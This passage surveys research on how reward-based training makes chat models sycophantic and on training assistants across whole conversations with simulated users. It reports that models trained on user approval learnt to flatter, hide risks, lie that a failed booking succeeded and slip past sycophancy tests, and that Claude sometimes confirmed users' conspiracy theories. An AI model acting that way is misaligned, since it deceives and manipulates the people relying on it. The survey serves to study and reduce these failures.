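To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a reply endorsing the misconception above a reply that merely corrected it 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no reasons, while the endorsements were elaborate and persuasive, each chosen as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored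 higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and had no internet access, so they were probably misled by persuasive writing rather than by the pleasure of being agreed with. Both may influence a user who gives a thumbs-up.

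Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, but during reinforcement learning Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that the user said they liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so the reward model cannot have been the only cause.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

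Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs and when it reduces it. They start from the closed-form solution for the best policy, which multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β). They use the letter β for the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. With β as the penalty's weight, their theorem reads:

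change in the share of agreeing replies = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

A is 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The covariance is over replies from the reference model, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same replies. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average exp(r/β) than the other replies.

Suppose 40% of the reference model's replies agree with a false belief, the rest correct it, and every agreeing reply gets 0.5 more reward than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters pick the agreeing reply 62% of the time. At β = 1, each agreeing reply's weight is multiplied by exp(0.5), or 1.65, relative to a correction. The share of agreeing replies becomes 0.4 × 1.65 / (0.4 × 1.65 + 0.6), or 52%. The table also includes a model that initially agrees only 2% of the time.

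| β | Relative weight of an agreeing reply | Share agreeing, from 40% | Share agreeing, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 52% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 64% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 83% | 13% |

Optimisation can thus turn a modest majority preference among raters into behaviour that the policy shows almost every time. Even a six-point advantage, the largest that Sharma and colleagues found for any one feature, corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 and would raise the share of responses that agree with the mistake from 40% to 64% at β = 0.25. If the model seldom agrees with the mistake before optimisation, the share stays much lower, though strong optimisation still raises it.

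Comparing average rewards predicts whether agreement will rise or fall when optimisation is weak, but not reliably when it is strong. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing replies earn 0 and the other 10% are charming and earn 3, so agreeing replies average 0.3. With weak optimisation (β = 5), agreement falls from 40% to 39.5%. With stronger optimisation (β = 1), it rises to 54%, because the exponential gives the few charming replies much more weight. A developer who tested only an early, lightly optimised version could wrongly conclude that the reward was safe.

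These formulas describe a policy at the optimum, but real training usually stops well short of it. Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, with a power of each reply's reward rank in place of the exponential.

### Where the preference for agreement comes from

In the theory, the reward gap comes only from comparisons in which one reply agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. The gap depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing reply winning, so a decisive loss counts for more than a narrow win. If an agreeing reply beats nine possible corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth 99% of the time, the average slightly favours correction. Showing raters some excellent corrections may therefore do more good than collecting many comparisons with mediocre ones.

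A reward model can learn to favour agreement itself even from politically balanced data, because raters can prefer replies that agree with a conservative user and also replies that agree with a progressive one.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because people who hold a misconception will prefer to see it confirmed. They did not test this. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up votes are an especially risky signal, since they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

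For the paper's experiments, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, so training could reduce sycophancy overall while increasing it on a large minority of them.

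The experimenters then ran best-of-n sampling with a different model. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward gap therefore predicted the behaviour of a model that had not written the scored replies. But the scored replies came from explicit instructions to agree or correct, so the 30% to 40% may not carry over to replies that a model writes without such instructions.

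Sycophancy has sources other than reward. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from five families, ranging from pretrained to released versions, on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already moved towards an answer that someone had suggested in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Giving the professor more weight is a reasonable use of evidence, but it can look like sycophancy when the professor is wrong.

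By contrast, when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model abandoned them more often than its pretrained version. In the OLMo 2 family, this tendency grew at every stage, while in the Tülu 3 family it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and DPO then reduced it. Since supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, imitating example answers was enough to produce the tendency in Tülu 3, although the examples may themselves have come from models trained on human feedback. Yao and colleagues mostly tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured only which answer letter the models chose, so their findings may not extend to advice or open conversation.

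### Penalising agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the average over its corrections. When every agreeing reply gets 0.5 more reward, λ is 0.5 for any β, and the share of agreeing replies returns to 40%. The penalised policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

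The penalty keeps training from amplifying sycophancy but doesn't reduce the sycophancy a model already had, so a model that began by endorsing 40% of false beliefs still endorses 40%. Applying it requires knowing which users hold a false belief and which replies agree with them. Agreement is often implicit, so a detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit them. Calculating λ for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts. They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement.

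OpenAI has since used a reward of this general kind. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On its offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

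These are large improvements, and the A/B figures come from real conversations. However, if the same kind of grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, the tests would miss any flattery that the grader does not detect. The baseline is also the latest GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI withdrew.

OpenAI still trains at least one part of its product on user behaviour. GPT-5 includes a router that decides which model answers a request, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The system card's description of training data does not specify whether votes still serve as a reward for the models themselves.

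Since then, OpenAI has reported more on emotional reliance, a related problem in which users come to depend on the chatbot for support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for it in October 2025, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. Later results have both improved and worsened. For example, OpenAI reported that the default GPT-5.1 model did slightly worse on this test than the October version of GPT-5.

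OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that took over ChatGPT in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. It reports a test for emotional reliance in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over long conversations, and a grader checks every message from the assistant. The main new model complied with policy in 96.1% of messages, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI regards the results as comparable and saw no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments. Checking every message suits this problem better than checking a single reply, because reliance builds up over a conversation.

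### Training on simulated approval

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's update, but Williams and Carroll showed what can happen when a model trains on approval from users who reward the wrong things. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held new conversations, the simulated users approved or disapproved, and the researchers updated it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data, where nobody compares two replies to the same message. The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

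| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learnt |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as using drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| A user wants to book a trip, and the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the failure | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
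| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it | To omit the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost never shown it in most of the settings. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also became more harmful after the same training.

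Two obvious safeguards did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like chats. Using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged the user from travelling, a subtler form of deception.

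The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety data improved the scores even where the harmful behaviour remained. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, but a general test could miss this behaviour because it may contain none of the cues that trigger it.

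The simulated users gave exploitable feedback because their instructions told them to, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. In the main experiments, the users' descriptions also hinted that they were gullible, though the result held without these hints. The study does show that a policy will find exploitable feedback if it is there. Williams and Carroll add that this is easier with users than with paid raters. A rater usually judges a conversation between other parties, while a user reveals their own personality and wishes in the chat, which the policy can use to tailor its replies.

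### Approval in real conversations

A large study of real conversations found that users tend to approve of exchanges that may harm their judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways in which an exchange could disempower a user:

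- **Distorted beliefs:** the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong.
- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner a message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

The classification measures the potential for harm, since researchers can rarely tell from one conversation what a user values or later does. By Anthropic's figures, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in some areas, reaching about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. The usual way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, in which a user proposed a theory, such as being the target of a conspiracy,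 and Claude emphatically confirmed it.

To measure approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. The pattern held across topics, so it does not arise simply because people rate personal advice more favorably than computer code.

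The ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements over their own. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average.

This is an observational study of people who chose to vote. Each vote covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A vulnerable person might also give a thumbs-up for kindness or practical help that came with the bad advice. Even so, a reward model trained on these votes would learn the association whatever its cause, and reinforcement learning would then shape the chatbot's replies accordingly.

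The study also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. From 3,600 synthetic conversations, the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce disempowering replies. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model for best-of-n sampling. The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as n increased. This reward model therefore did not favour disempowering replies as users' votes did, but it did not discourage them either, so it would not counteract the votes if a developer added them to the reward. However, the grader that classified the replies was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect.

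### Warmth and agreement

One could reasonably object that people may want a warm assistant and that researchers should not correct their taste. Someone who shares a first poem may want encouragement. *Who's in Charge?* itself warns against treating all deference as harmful, since people sensibly defer to doctors and other experts. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that sycophancy research does not examine how people perceive the replies, even though the concept depends on human perception. A reply that an automatic grader marks as flattery may seem merely polite to the user.

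Some users objected when OpenAI made its models less agreeable. In *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, Newgas recalls many complaints and calls to bring back the old model after GPT-5 launched. He attributes these partly to lower usage limits and weaker models, so they are poor evidence of how many people wanted flattery.

The objection is stronger for tone than for facts. If a user believes that his relatives are spying on him, an assistant can be kind without confirming the belief. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy only as agreement with a false belief, so their penalty would not apply to a gentle correction. OpenAI's plan to let users choose among several personalities also makes sense for tone, as long as the choice does not affect whether the assistant tells the truth.

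A thumbs-up on a warm but wrong reply rewards both the warmth and the error. A reward model can separate the two only if its data also contain replies that are warm and right. Developers can design paid comparisons that pair the two kinds of reply, but votes cover only what the current model happened to write.

Waiting longer before asking users for their opinion would solve part of the problem. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction could catch cases where someone regrets sending a message, but it would probably miss cases where a user adopted a false belief and is still grateful for it. Catching those requires someone other than the user to check whether the reply was true. Anthropic also points out that many users ask to be told what to do or whether they are right, and it considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient. Even if an assistant answered such a request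 accurately and without flattery, the user would still have handed over the decision.

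## CollabLLM and training on whole conversations with simulated users

Paid comparisons, heart reactions and thumbs-up votes mostly reward one reply at a time. When Meta trained its character chatbots with reinforcement learning, for example, it trained them only on the final reply of each logged conversation. Rewarding single replies favours a confident guess over a clarifying question, even if the question would lead to a better result a few messages later. To reward the question, a developer has to find out how the conversation would continue, which usually means simulating the user.

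### One request in several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when a request arrives in pieces. They split each of 600 requests from existing tests into fragments called shards. In one request, a math word problem, Jay builds 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one fact per message. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

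Fifteen models attempted each request ten times in each of three forms: the original message, a single message listing all the shards, and a conversation. Scores with the list averaged 95% of the original scores, so splitting the requests lost little information. In conversation, scores fell by an average of 39%. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test.

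| Task | Original message | All shards in one message | One shard at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of many documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The models did worse in the conversations even though they had an advantage there, since they could try an answer after any message and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

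Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs on the same request more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a complete answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. When the user then supplied the missing facts, the models patched the old answer instead of starting again. Two reasoning models did no better than the rest, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when the original request came in a single message.

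Laban and colleagues left out creative tasks because their quality is hard to score. In a seventh task, two models translated a document as well in instalments as all at once, presumably because each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation unchanged. Performance seems to drop when a new message changes the whole answer. This often happens with a story or speech, where a late request for a lighter tone affects every paragraph. *TurnWise* (2026) adds some evidence from general chat, where GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than its single-turn replies would suggest.

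### Retests on newer models

The problem has shrunk mainly in programming. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, but some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the same requests and tested eight models. Average accuracy was 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% in conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% on code, but from 94% to 42% on database queries.

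In the same study, when a simulated user suggested a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell by a further 8 points, although the task was the same as before. About 60% of the new errors contained the rejected suggestion. Even harmless questions from the user about an existing requirement lowered accuracy by 4 points. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, let users revise details and switch tasks as well. GPT-5.5's score dropped from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing real software.

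Since the models can solve these tasks from one message, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes their failures in multi-turn conversation to misread intentions rather than missing ability. This makes it reasonable to hope that training on conversations could fix much of the problem.

### A conversation as a decision process

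Reinforcement learning typically describes a task with several steps as a decision process. At each step, the learner takes an action in the current state, and a transition produces the next state. In a conversation, the state is the history so far and the action is the assistant's reply. The user provides the transition, because their next message determines the next state. The assistant never sees the user's goal and has to infer it from the messages.

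A reply's long-term value is then

Q(h, y) = average final reward of the conversations that continue from history h after reply y

Training on the next reply alone replaces this average with a judgement of y itself. Estimating Q is harder because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which replies led to the final result. Suppose a conversation scores 0.9 although one of its five replies ignored the user's question. The simplest method gives all five replies a reward of 0.9, so training on this conversation reinforces the bad reply along with the good ones. The error averages out only over many conversations, because those with such replies score lower on average.

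Differences between users make training on whole conversations slower. Two people with the same goal may react differently to the same reply, and one may give up, so the final score varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use choices between two complete conversations as feedback, rather than scores for individual replies. A reply is valuable if the conversations that follow it tend to be preferred to those that the current policy produces.

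This approach aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption that every conversation has a hidden score. People might prefer a brisk lesson to a thorough one, the thorough one to a funny one, and the funny one to the brisk one, and no set of scores can represent that cycle. Shani and colleagues proved that the method converges to the equilibrium in an idealised setting with few enough states to list. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, a version for language models beat RLHF applied to single turns.

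Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address a different weakness. A fixed dataset contains conversations in which some other model wrote the earlier replies. A policy trained on them has little practice in continuing its own conversations, with its own mistakes in them. Their method, REFUEL, therefore has the current policy talk to a simulated user. At some turn the policy writes two replies, A and B, and each conversation runs on to its end. Training then adjusts the policy so that

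β × [log(π(A)/π_old(A)) − log(π(B)/π_old(B))] ≈ R(A) − R(B)

R is the reward collected from that turn onwards, π_old is the policy at the start of the round, and β again controls how far the policy moves. The left side resembles the reward difference in DPO, but the target is a measured difference in future reward, whereas DPO uses only which reply was preferred. If A's conversation earns 0.4 more and β is 1, the probability of A relative to B should rise by a factor of exp(0.4), or about 1.5. The two conversations are identical up to that reply, so the difference between them comes from the reply and from chance. After this training, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion in long conversations with a simulated user.

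### How CollabLLM estimates a reply's value

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the same idea to writing, coding and mathematics with a user who starts with a vague request. They call their estimate of Q the multiturn-aware reward, and compute it as follows:

1. The assistant writes a candidate reply.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, responds, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns.
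3. The simulation repeats from the same candidate reply, for three continuations in all.
4. A formula scores each of the three conversations, and their average is the candidate's reward.

The score for a conversation has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success is measured by passing tests for code, a correct final answer for mathematics, and BLEU for documents. BLEU measures how many words and phrases the draft shares with a finished article. The second part penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, with λ set at 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents. The third part is an LLM judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

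The simulated user has the finished article or the full problem, along with instructions to say little at first, make occasional mistakes and end the chat when satisfied. The reward involves no human judgements of replies, so CollabLLM uses the optimisation methods of RLHF without most of the human feedback. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B both with PPO and with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies.

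CollabLLM contrasts its method with earlier multi-turn methods, which it describes as rewarding completed conversations after the fact and so learning only correlations. That description fits REFUEL poorly, because REFUEL also branches the conversation to compare two replies. The more distinctive parts of CollabLLM are its reward, which includes a penalty for taking up the user's time, and its use of open-ended document writing.

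### An immediate answer or a question

One of Wu and colleagues' test cases illustrates how the reward works. A user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a complete program that also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Reply B first asks about the user's preferences. The numbers below are invented, with λ set to 0.0005.

| Continuation | Passes tests | Tokens | Charge | Interactivity | Reward |
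|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| A, second | 0 | 1,400 | 0.70 | 0.4 | −0.30 |
| A, third | 0 | 1,400 | 0.70 | 0.4 | −0.30 |
| B, first | 1 | 600 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.50 |
| B, second | 1 | 700 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 1.45 |
| B, third | 0 | 800 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The program averages 0.07 and the question 1.12, so training favours the question. In the real case, a judge that rated only the helpfulness of the immediate reply scored the program higher, but the multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question once the simulation ran for two turns.

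In the example, 0.33 of the 1.05 gap comes from passing more tests, 0.32 from shorter conversations and 0.40 from interactivity. Even if both replies led to equally good code after equally long conversations, the question would still score 0.40 higher. The instructions for the interactivity judge in CollabLLM's evaluation give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If the training judge applies a similar standard, training rewards the model for asking questions as well as for what they achieve.

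Three continuations also give only a rough estimate. Suppose reply A leads to working code a third of the time and reply B two thirds of the time. With three continuations each, A would score higher than B in 10% of cases and tie with it in another 22%. More continuations would improve the estimate, but each one requires several further messages from two language models.

### CollabLLM with simulated and real users

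The next table compares the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions and be proactive, and the version of CollabLLM trained with DPO on fresh conversations.

| Measure, in conversations with simulated users | Original | Proactive instructions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: passes tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
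| Documents: interactivity (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Documents: tokens from the assistant | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the better baseline, while the absolute gains are about two to four points. Interactivity rose far more, but training had rewarded it directly. The more convincing evidence for looking ahead comes from the document task, where versions trained with simulated continuations beat those rewarded only for the immediate reply.

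Training a model to ask questions can also make it ask too many. On a separate set of questions about short passages, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked for unnecessary clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Wu and colleagues still count these results as good generalisation.

They then recruited 201 people on Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns, without knowing which it was. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original. Ratings of the original model declined between the sixth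 and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose.

One participant said that CollabLLM raised things "you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information. This result from real users is stronger evidence than the simulated scores, because people judged the finished document and the whole experience. But the groups were small, and all three assistants used a model that was already modest in 2025.

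### Dividing the credit between turns

CollabLLM handles credit assignment by running new continuations for every candidate reply. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes ITPO, a method that uses less compute and needs only the final score of each conversation.

ITPO trains a second language model alongside the policy. It scores each token in a reply by subtracting the token's log probability under a fixed reference model from its log probability under the second model, then multiplying by a constant. Training adjusts the second model so that the sum of these scores over all the assistant's replies predicts whether the conversation succeeded. The sum for a single reply then estimates that reply's contribution.

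The values for single tokens turned out to be erratic, with words like "please" scoring high at one stage of training and low at the next. The sums over whole replies settled much sooner. A normalised version of ITPO converts these sums into shares of the final score:

share of turn k = exp(Rₖ/η) / sum of exp(Rⱼ/η) over all turns j

Rₖ is the sum for turn k, and η controls how evenly the credit is spread across turns. Suppose a conversation scores 0.8 and its three replies have sums of 1, 0 and 0. At η = 1, their shares are 58%, 21% and 21%, so the first reply receives 0.46 and the others 0.17 each. A very small η would give nearly all of the 0.8 to the first reply, and a very large η would split it nearly equally.

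Wang and colleagues tested ITPO on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations. They report better results than when every turn received the same score or an LLM judge divided the credit. In one tutoring conversation, the first reply, which cleared up an ambiguity, soon received the highest reward, as one would hope. However, a language model again played the user, and the document score again measured overlap with a finished article. ITPO can only divide up the final score, so if that score measures document quality poorly, the turn rewards will too.

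Another approach avoids credit assignment. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses two copies of the same model. One receives the complete request in a single message, and the other receives it spread over a conversation. After some supervised fine-tuning, the method trains the second copy to match the first copy's word probabilities for the final answer. On mathematics, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their single-message accuracy. But the method requires a complete version of the request, which someone still working out what their story is about could not write.

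### When only the simulated user changes

Results from simulated conversations depend on how well the simulator imitates people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users.

The main simulators all used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model. Three followed instructions to play a user. The first wrote every message itself, the second started from a real user's opening message, and the third also received a personality, such as an impatient one. Suh and colleagues made the fourth by fine-tuning the model on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They trained the assistants, which had 3 billion parameters, with GRPO. Each conversation lasted up to five turns, and two LLM judges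 who knew the user's goal scored it.

In the main test, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants side by side. At each turn they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
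| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

"Untrained" here means without this round of reinforcement learning. Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's reward in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 but brought no detectable benefit to real people. When the same assistant talked to the fine-tuned simulator, its reward was only 72.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-player.

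Suh and colleagues explain this by the user's role in the decision process. A role-playing model writes tidy, cooperative and predictable messages, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations. Real people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. When the simulated user did more of this, the gap between assistants trained with the two kinds of simulator widened as the conversation went on.

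A larger set of tests used WildBench, which has 1,024 difficult real conversations with a checklist for judging the final reply. Training with the basic role-player raised the share of satisfied checklist items from 51.1% to 53.6%. Real opening messages brought it to 56.6%, personalities to 57.7% and the fine-tuned simulator to 61.5%. The fine-tuned simulator's lead over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing (12.9 points) and role play (11.8 points). There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding, which makes sense because a correct program depends less on what the user wants than a good story does.

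Making the role-player larger did not help significantly, but a fine-tuned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the share of satisfied items to 64.8%. Presumably, a more capable role-player writes more fluently but no more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates real messages more closely.

WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator, since both draw on WildChat. The 283 participants were not part of that data, so their choices are better evidence, and they showed only a modest advantage. LLM judges also supplied the reward in training, and the assistants may have learnt some of the judges' biases. Nobody yet knows whether the result holds for assistants as large as the ones companies deploy.

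Suh and colleagues' study does not overturn CollabLLM's result with real users, even though CollabLLM relied on a role-playing simulated user. CollabLLM used a larger assistant, and its reward included task success and a penalty for length. Its participants also talked to one assistant throughout and rated the whole conversation. In Suh and colleagues' design, both assistants continued from the same history, so if one asked a useful question, the other could use the answer too. This fairly tests which reply people prefer in a real conversation, but it probably understates the benefit of planning ahead.

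### Training models to act as users

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) similarly finds that better assistants make worse simulated users. Developers train assistants to write complete, well-organised messages, while people often put in little effort and refine their request as they go. The paper introduces models trained to play users. In coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o scored 74.6% with ordinary role-players but 57.4% with these models, so tests with role-players may have made assistants look better than they are.

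Making the simulator realistic doesn't settle who decides whether a conversation went well. Williams and Carroll's simulated users both wrote the messages and supplied the approval used as reward, and the models learnt to manipulate them. Suh and colleagues kept simulated users for the messages but had LLM judges supply the reward, which therefore depends on how good those judges are.

A simulator can also become less realistic over time. The fine-tuned simulator learnt from people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and people may respond differently to an assistant that asks more questions. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, or branching short simulations off real conversations. Both approaches need recent human conversations, much as Anthropic and Meta needed fresh comparisons to keep their reward models useful.

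## Rewards for stories and other creative writing

CollabLLM scored a document partly by its overlap with a finished article. This works poorly for fiction, because two good stories written to the same prompt may share almost no phrases. A reward for stories has to come from people's judgements, or from a model that approximates them.

### Happy endings from GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started with a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had been fine-tuned on books. Given a passage of 32 to 64 tokens, the model generated 24 more, about a sentence. Hired labellers picked the best of four such continuations, which meant the most positive and happy for one model and the most vividly descriptive for another.

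A choice among four needs a slightly wider version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(labeller picks A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D))]

If A has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the formula predicts that labellers will pick A 48% of the time.

PPO then trained the policy on this reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty mattered more than usual because labellers judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. They adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target of 10 for happiness and 6 for description. In a test without the penalty, the model wrote lines like "! These These These sound flowed instantly".

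With 5,000 human choices per style, labellers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear further gain. Five thousand choices is a small amount of data, especially as two labellers picked the same happiest continuation only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. Labellers also preferred the happiness model trained on human choices, in 77% of cases, to one trained on the score of a classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews.

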